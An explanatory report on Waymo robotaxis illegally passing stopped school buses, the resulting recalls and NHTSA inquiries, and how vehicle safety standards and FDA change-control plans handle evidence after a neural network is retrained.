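Waymo had received 20 citations by 1 December, the district told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates four more to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, bringing the total to 24. Other reports give slightly lower totals for about the same dates. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) also lists an incident on 14 January that apparently isn't among the 24.

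### What the recall explains

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to two features of the software that worked badly together.

1. The car stops, or starts to stop, for a school bus.
2. It predicts what the vehicles around it intend to do.
3. It wrongly concludes that it is blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. It moves off to get out of the way, while the bus's lights are still flashing or its stop arm is still out.

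Waymo's cars had long tried not to block priority vehicles. The trouble began with a software release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September and changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. After the update, the cars no longer prioritized getting out of the way over staying still for a bus. This was a regression in a feature that the engineers had not set out to change.

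The public record doesn't show whether Waymo retrained a network, changed a written rule or did both. Waymo may well use a learned model to predict what other drivers will do, but it could have changed the order of the car's priorities with a single line of code. The case therefore can't show how well retraining works. But developers who retrain a network face the same difficulty as Waymo in establishing that a repair has worked once the system is back on the road.

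The recall also accounts for only some of the violations. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had issued 19 by then, so at least seven must have had another cause. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) counts six cases in Atlanta from May to 11 November, so at least one came before the August release.

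The videos also support this. In some that NewsNation describes, the car did not stop before reaching the bus, or it passed the first stop arm, stopped beside the bus and then passed the second. Waymo said that in the filmed Atlanta incident, the bus was blocking a driveway and its lights and stop sign were not visible. Failing to detect a signal is a different error from detecting it and proceeding anyway. As with the driver-monitoring cameras, one kind of wrong output had several causes, and fixing the most common one would leave the others in place.

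### A wrong answer from a person

The violation of 12 January had yet another cause, a wrong answer from a human. NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on a four-lane Austin street. Three other cars drove past the bus. The Waymo car then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind followed it.

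The software had acted correctly until it requested help. A better-trained network might not have needed help, but Waymo could also have changed what assistants see, how they are trained or whether one answer is enough to send a car past a bus. Waymo's onboard check for illegal manoeuvres might not help, because it can enforce the school-bus law only if the software registers the signals as active, and here an assistant had answered that they weren't. Using such answers as training labels would also teach the network this mistake.

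### Seven buses in a car park

In early December the district offered Waymo its buses and a car park for testing. Waymo brought two cars and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In a statement quoted in The Independent's *Waymo cars are still breaking the law in Austin*, Waymo said the purpose was to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". That suggests the company was also working on how its cars recognise a bus's signals, which is a different problem from the one in the recall.

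The district's transport director said that two or three more violations followed. The data may still have been useful, because Waymo would have needed time to label the recordings, change the software, test it and install it, and nobody outside the company knows when or whether it did so. But a car park is also a poor substitute for a street, because even many recordings of flashing lights on seven buses may not show how the car behaves when a lorry hides the stop arm or traffic builds up behind it.

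### Why the fleet found what testing had missed

Waymo doesn't explain in its filing why the tests of the August release missed the fault, but they could have missed it because it was rare. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the company told a local television station its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. If that means 3,000, the fleet would have met about 24,000 buses in the roughly eight weeks from mid-September to mid-November, and 12 citations would be one for every 2,000 encounters. A test with 1,000 realistic encounters would then have had about a 61% chance of revealing nothing.

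The true failure rate was probably higher, since many violations would have gone uncited. More simulated encounters would have helped only if they included the combination that caused the failures, in which the car stopped correctly and then misjudged what another driver wanted. Testers who checked only whether the car stopped would have counted these encounters as passes.

A fleet also encounters situations as often as they occur, so dividing its failures by its encounters gives the failure rate directly, without the importance weights that a guided search needs. However, the public is exposed to each failure while the company collects the evidence, and the faulty release was in wide use for about two months.

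Waymo's own monitoring picked up an event on 22 September that led to no citation, and in October its engineers were studying a rise in the number of buses its cars had passed. But a car that doesn't recognise a stop arm may not record that it has passed one. Austin's cameras, mounted on all 519 of its buses, didn't have that weakness because they didn't rely on Waymo's models. A city without such cameras would have depended much more on the company's own records.

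### Whether the November update worked

Austin's figures allow a rough before-and-after comparison. The school district recorded 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, about 1.5 a week. Excluding about three weeks of holidays, there were a little over five school weeks from 18 November to mid-January. The district recorded five violations in that time, compared with about eight expected at the earlier rate.

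If violations happen independently at a steady rate and the expected number is m, the probability of exactly k is

P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

With m = 8, the chance of five or fewer is about 19%, so a drop of this size could easily have followed an update that had no effect.

Suppose the update removed the fault described in the recall and affected nothing else. If all 12 citations that Waymo linked to the fault came from Austin, the other seven violations amount to about 0.6 a week, so one would expect about three after the update. With m = 3, the chance of five or more is about 18%. The five violations are therefore about as consistent with an update that had no effect as with one that worked as designed.

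The choice of baseline matters too. The district's count rose from 12 on 29 October to 19 by 14 November, about three a week. At that rate, we would expect about 16 violations after the update, and the chance of five or fewer would be about 0.1%. But the district may have found some of the earlier violations late, and using the worst fortnight as the baseline makes the next period look better. The number of Waymo cars in Austin may also have changed.

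Waymo's strongest evidence came in November 2026, when NHTSA announced its new inquiry. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the company said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. At the old rate of 1.5 violations a week, the probability of two weeks without one is about 5%, which is the 3/n rule in another form. About 20 school weeks passed between the end of March and early November. If Waymo's cars met as many buses as before and the district continued to cite them, the old rate could not have persisted in Austin.

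That doesn't show that the November 2025 update was responsible, because Waymo has changed its software since. Cars may also have passed buses without Waymo being cited, since somebody has to record a violation and send a citation.

### What NHTSA's majority means

NHTSA opened the new inquiry, called a recall query, on 6 November 2026. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and the agency will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA says it opened the query because most of the incidents it identified in its first investigation happened after 17 November 2025.

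The public counts, by contrast, show more violations before that date than after it. Austin had 19 early violations and Atlanta had six, for a total of 25. There were at most nine later ones: five in Austin, the incident of 14 January, and up to three more in Atlanta, where Blad reports a total of nine by late January. If NHTSA's total includes all 25 early cases, it must also include at least 26 later ones, so at least 17 later cases are missing from the two districts' published figures.

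NHTSA marked its total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Some of the additional cases may come from other cities or from the weeks between January and March. Others may never have led to a citation, because NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a list of questions sent to Waymo, uses a broad definition. It includes passing a bus that is only starting to extend its stop arm or one that has finished loading.

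The cars could have had most of their incidents after the update and still have failed less often per bus, if the later period was longer or they met more buses in it. Calculating the failure rate requires the number of stopped buses the cars encountered before and after the update. NHTSA asked Waymo for that number, vehicle by vehicle, in December 2025, but neither appears to have published the answer. The query therefore shows that passing buses remained a problem after the remedy, but not whether the remedy failed, fixed one cause among several, or came too early to deal with faults that later releases introduced.

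### Whether people learn faster from a ticket

A police official for the district told FOX 7 Austin that about 98% of drivers cited for passing a school bus don't receive another citation. Waymo received 24 in five months, which on its face suggests that its robotaxis, unlike most drivers, don't learn from their mistakes.

The comparison is mostly unfair, because it sets one person against a whole fleet. Suppose a driver meets 40 stopped buses in a school year and illegally passes one in 2,000, the rate assumed above for Waymo. Her chance of getting through the year without another citation is

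(1 − 1/2,000)^40 ≈ 0.98

A driver whose behavior did not change after her ticket would therefore match the district's figure. A fleet that illegally passed buses at the same rate per encounter, but met 3,000 buses a week, would commit one or two violations every week. Waymo's first 19 violations were about 0.3% of the more than 6,700 school bus citations the district had mailed since August, although that percentage is hard to interpret without Waymo's share of the traffic.

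The district does have a point, though, because only one driver learns from a ticket, while Waymo can install a correction in every car within two weeks. It is reasonable to expect the fleet's failure rate to fall quickly after its first few mistakes, and to judge the company by whether it does. Waymo said that its update had made the cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That may be true, and five human drivers passed the same bus on the street where the remote assistant gave the wrong answer. But a fair check of the claim requires the number of violations per stopped bus for both Waymo and human drivers.

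### The crash record

Waymo has much better evidence about crashes. The company reports that its cars have 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) adds that independent analyses by the technology news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

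Those figures are compatible with the school bus violations. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault it recalled, so the violations don't appear in crash statistics. Even if one had injured a child, a single crash would barely change an average over more than 100 million miles. A parent might still reasonably prefer a street with Waymo's cars to one without them, since a 92% reduction in pedestrian injuries could outweigh the risk from a few illegally passed buses. But the parent couldn't be sure without knowing how often passing a bus leads to hitting a child, and 24 violations without a collision are too few to estimate a risk that small.

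### Keeping the cars away from trouble

In 2026 Waymo responded differently to two other faults. On 20 April, one of its empty cars detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in. The same day, the company used weather controls and map changes to stop its cars from operating at times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed on 6 May for 3,791 vehicles, describes these restrictions as an interim remedy while the final one is in development. NHTSA (2026) accepted the notice but asked the company for the missing description of the final remedy.

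In June Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems because the cars could enter a closed freeway construction zone and continue at speed. It again restricted where the cars could drive, this time by limiting their use of freeways, while it worked on software to detect and avoid such zones, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

A restriction of this kind reduces risk by making the car meet the dangerous situation less often, whereas retraining is meant to make the car less likely to fail when it does. It may take months to find out whether retraining has worked. A restriction can work on the first day, even if nobody yet knows why the car fails, and it can't cause regressions in the network because it leaves the weights unchanged.

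Restricting where the cars drive works only if the company can tell in advance where the danger will be, and only while the restriction lasts. By November 2026 California's regulator had barred Waymo from the state's freeways after a series of incidents in which its cars entered active construction zones. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo then stopped driving on freeways throughout the US and filed another recall over closed freeway lanes, for which it was still developing a remedy. A second recall that day concerned officers directing traffic by hand, for which Waymo had already completed a software update.

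School buses run at known hours, so a restriction on service at those times was practical, and the district had proposed one. The violation on 12 January happened at 7:55 a.m., within the hours the district had asked Waymo to avoid. Waymo had no software fix for the floods, but in Austin it had one that it believed worked. It continued to operate there, although it could not have determined from two months of violations whether it was right. Pausing would have removed about eight hours of service each school day, including both rush hours, and if Waymo's crash figures are correct, some of its passengers would have travelled with more dangerous drivers instead.

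## Safety standards and medical device rules: what counts as evidence after retraining

Waymo judged for itself that its school-bus update was ready. Within weeks the regulator was asking about further violations, and almost a year later it opened a formal inquiry into whether the update had worked. Car and medical device makers can also follow rules written beforehand. International standards for road vehicles describe the evidence that engineers should gather before release. In the US, a medical device maker can agree with its regulator in advance on the tests for a future update.

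### Three standards for cars

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when an electrical or electronic system malfunctions, for example because a sensor breaks or the braking software has a bug. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in that situation and whether the driver could prevent the harm. As Borg and colleagues explain, these ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, and level D requires the most rigorous development and testing.

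Salay and Czarnecki point out that the standard relies on this rigour to keep errors acceptably rare, instead of measuring how often they occur. That makes sense for written software, whose bugs come from mistakes that a careful process can prevent or catch. But a team can follow every step correctly and still train a network that misses one pedestrian in 1,000.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur although nothing has broken. A camera and a network may both work as designed and still miss a white trailer against a bright sky. The standard divides situations into four groups, shown here for a network that detects stop signs:

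| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A sign in daylight, which the network detects in tests | A sign in thick fog, which the network misses in tests |
| Unknown | A sign with a sticker on it, which nobody has tested but the network would detect | A half-hidden sign in fog, which nobody has tested and the network would miss |

Engineers try to shrink both unsafe groups by searching for unknown hazards and then making the known ones safe. This work continues after the system is in use, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). Fahmy and colleagues say a high accuracy score isn't enough, because engineers remain responsible for hazardous situations missing from the test set. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) object that the standard requires data that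 closely approximate the real world but gives no practical guidance on collecting them.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to AI. ISO concluded that uses of AI vary too much and change too quickly for it to set detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptable. Each manufacturer must therefore make its own argument that its system is safe, with evidence for every claim. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026.

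### Following one missed stop sign

*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) works through an example for BSI, the British standards body, in which a car's network detects stop signs. The network must detect stop signs in at least 95% of the video frames in which one is within 80 metres of the car, place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position, and rarely report a sign that isn't there. Hawkins combines these requirements into one score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90.

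The network has to reach that score at four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and at three levels each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, although some may be impossible in practice.

Suppose a driverless car with this network drives past a half-hidden stop sign in thick fog. Its engineers could handle the failure as follows.

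1. They find the event in the car's records. The situation was unknown and unsafe, and is now known and unsafe.
2. They look for the cause. A damaged camera or a bug in the image-processing code would fall under ISO 26262. If everything worked as designed, ISO 21448 applies, and the likely cause is a shortage of such images in the training data. A program like HUDD could show whether other errors share this cause.
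3. They estimate the risk from how often cars meet such signs, how often the network misses them and how much harm could follow.
4. They choose countermeasures, which may include retraining.
5. If they retrain, they collect or generate images of half-hidden signs in fog, label them and add them to the training data.
6. People who took no part in the development test the new network against all the requirements, using their own data. Engineers then test it in the complete vehicle before the manufacturer decides whether to release it.

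They should also add the situation to the written requirements. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, another 2026 paper, notes that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving requirements partly from weaknesses found in operation.

### Retraining as one countermeasure among several

Retraining may not be the best choice in step four. Fahmy and colleagues mention adding different types of sensor or redundant components. Radar can't read a stop sign, but a map of known signs could tell the car to expect one. The car could also slow down when the network is unsure, which would give it more and closer views of the sign. Or the manufacturer could stop its cars from driving in thick fog.

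Suppose a fleet passes 100 half-hidden stop signs in thick fog each year and misses 50 of them. Retraining that cuts the miss rate to 10% leaves ten missed signs. If the cars are instead programmed not to drive in thick fog, and they detect it nine times out of ten, they will still pass ten of the signs and miss five. With both measures, they miss about one, assuming the two kinds of error are independent. That assumption is optimistic, because an unusual kind of fog might cause both the fog detector and the sign detector to fail.

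ISO/PAS 8800 requires engineers to report to the team responsible for the whole vehicle if a component meets its requirements in only some of its operating conditions. That team can then restrict where the car drives or add another safeguard. Hawkins's example provides evidence for such a restriction, because his chosen network kept its score above 0.90 only up to a moderate amount of artificial haze.

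Converting a risk for the whole car into a target for its network is harder than the example suggests. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that manufacturers have already done this, and argues that they haven't for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over.

A network can meet the 95% target and still be unsafe. Suppose a car passes 100 stop signs in 1,000 miles and can safely miss only one. If engineers pool the frames from all the signs, a network could meet the target by detecting 95 signs in every frame and five foggy ones in none. The car would then miss five signs. This can happen because errors in successive frames of the same foggy scene tend to occur together.

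### Medical devices: agreeing the tests before retraining

In the US, a manufacturer must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Retraining the device's network can be such a change. The manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in the original application. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer may make the changes described in it without applying again.

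The current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), keeps the three parts of the December 2024 version, which describes them as follows.

1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. It also states how often updates will happen, whether software will install them automatically, and whether every device will receive the same one.
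2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and install each update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

In February 2020, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. It was an early example of a device authorised together with a plan for later changes.

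A program that looks for melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs might miss too many cases on dark skin because its training data contained few examples of them. The FDA considers retraining on new data suitable for a plan if the data are of the same type and come from the patients the device is meant for. The plan for this program might require the new version to find at least 90% of melanomas on dark skin, and allow the detection rate on lighter skin to fall by no more than two percentage points.

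If the retrained program misses either mark, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. The FDA says significant changes outside an authorised plan will probably need a new application, and selling a device that deviates from its plan is generally illegal. A plan can't extend the program to a different disease, because planned changes must stay within the device's intended use. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the August version includes a flowchart to help manufacturers decide which regulatory route a change must take.

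Setting the pass marks in advance stops a manufacturer from choosing whichever measure improved. But the test set must also be large enough. If it contains 200 melanomas on lighter skin and the program finds 90% of them, the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so a fall of two points could easily go unnoticed. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 3,500 melanomas.

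Repeated attempts can also let an inadequate update pass. If a manufacturer tests ten inadequate updates, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The FDA requires test data that the model has never seen in training, but even this data can become less reliable as evidence if developers use it to choose among many retrained versions. A good plan would therefore limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data.

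### Why a clean record doesn't carry over

Retraining changes a network's weights and so produces a new function, even if the design and most of the training data stay the same. Correct answers from the old network, however many, are evidence about the old function. In the terms of ISO 21448, a situation that was known to be safe may have become unsafe, and nobody will know until someone tests it again.

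The old record can still help if engineers know how often retraining broke a correct answer. For the same distribution of inputs,

new failure rate = old failure rate − share of inputs fixed + share of inputs newly wrong

The share fixed can't be negative, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of inputs newly wrong

Suppose the old network processed three million representative inputs without a failure. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate is below about one in a million with 95% confidence. Engineers then compare both networks on 30,000 fresh inputs and find no new errors. By the same rule, the retrained network newly fails on fewer than about one input in 10,000. Its total failure rate could therefore be as high as 101 in a million. The smaller test accounts for 100 of those 101, so the old network's record adds little evidence about the new one. To support a claim close to the original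 one, the comparison would also need about three million inputs.

After retraining the stop-sign network, engineers would need to repeat these tests:

- They test it on half-hidden signs in fog that they kept out of the retraining, to see whether the repair generalises.
- They measure missed signs, false detections and position errors separately in all the required conditions. The combined score could stay at 0.90 even if the network missed more signs, provided it made fewer false detections.
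- They search again for failures.
- They check the network's stated confidence and any detector for unfamiliar inputs that relies on its internal values. If retraining shifts those values, an alarm that worked with the old network may stay silent with the new one.
- They test the network on the car's own hardware and with the rest of the driving system.

Engineers should also run the old network on any new tests. Sahu and Carlan recommend adding test cases that expose failures, which initially lowers measured performance. If engineers compared the new network's score on this harder test with the old network's score on the easier one, a successful repair could look like a regression.

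Some evidence remains valid after retraining. The results of tests of the camera's heat resistance or the brakes' strength don't depend on the network's weights, so engineers don't need to repeat those tests. Tests of how late the car can brake for a sign still provide valid evidence about the brakes, but not about the distance at which the retrained network detects the sign.

### When partial retesting is enough

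Repeating every test delays the repair, and people remain exposed to the known failure in the meantime. Most of a network's answers also stay the same after retraining. In the comparison of 16 repair methods, retraining caused new errors on about 2% of test images on average. These are arguments for testing only the repaired situation and those closely related to it, and relying on the old results for the rest. The FDA allows a manufacturer to propose validation that covers only a subset of the original tests, if the manufacturer explains and justifies the difference.

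For a safety-critical system, 2% is a lot, and engineers can't tell which 2% it will be by reading the weights. Waymo's recall involved a release that changed how cars predicted other drivers' intentions and, as a side effect, made them drive past school buses.

Partial retesting is easier to justify when engineers compare the old and retrained networks side by side. They run both on a large collection of recorded inputs, which needs no labels, and have people examine only the inputs on which the answers differ. Suppose the networks disagree on 2,000 of three million images, and people find that the new network is right on 1,500 of them and wrong on 500. By labelling only 2,000 images, the engineers have learned that retraining introduced an error on about one image in 6,000. They can also look for a pattern in the 500 new errors.

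The recordings must represent real use and must not include training data. The method works better for recognising signs than for driving, because if the new network brakes earlier than the old one, other drivers will react differently, and the recording can't show how. Engineers then need simulation or new road tests.

A manufacturer can also justify reusing old test results by limiting where the new network acts. For example, it could keep the old network for clear weather and send only foggy images to the retrained one. The old test results stay valid wherever the old network still gives the answer, because its behaviour there is unchanged. Engineers would have to test the retrained network in fog, and also the switch between the two networks. If the switch sometimes mistakes clear images for foggy ones, they must test the new network on those as well.

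Partial retesting can therefore be enough when the reliability target is modest or the system's design limits what the change can affect. If a network is allowed to fail only once in a million inputs, finding that most answers stayed the same doesn't justify partial retesting.

### What the National Academies found missing

The National Academies conclude that learned components don't currently meet safety-critical standards. The components' training relies on statistical assumptions that discount rare events, and developers can't guarantee consistent performance in all operating conditions.

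The National Academies want developers to divide the conditions into scenarios, set stricter error limits where mistakes would do more harm, and collect training and test data for each one. This addresses the averaging problem, since good results in sunshine could no longer make up for bad ones in fog, but it takes far more data. By the 3/n rule, showing an error rate below 10% in one scenario takes about 30 images without an error. Covering all 1,728 combinations in Hawkins's example would take about 52,000 images of stop signs, roughly as many as his whole dataset contained for 43 classes of sign. Showing an error rate below 1% in each would take about 518,000. If developers then retrain on the errors they find, they need new images to test those scenarios again.

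Developers also lack good tools for specifying how much data a network needs and how varied it must be. A network may get the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, one network that distinguished bears from dogs relied on snow in the background. A test set in which bears also stand in snow would not reveal this, so the National Academies call for better test design and better ways of explaining a network's answers.

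The hardest gap concerns objects that nobody expected. The National Academies want each component to raise an alarm when it receives an input unlike its training data. But developers can test the alarm only on unfamiliar objects they have thought of, and they can't check before release whether those resemble the ones the system will encounter.

The National Academies want components redesigned to maintain verified accuracy throughout their operating conditions, yet they accept that cars and robots will meet new things within those conditions. This demand is difficult to satisfy because developers can verify accuracy only for the scenarios they have listed. For other scenarios, Sahu and Carlan propose monitors that check inputs while the system is running and stop it from acting on the network's output when an input is too unfamiliar. These monitors will miss some unfamiliar inputs, so a manufacturer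 still has to watch for failures after release and be ready to restrict or withdraw the system.
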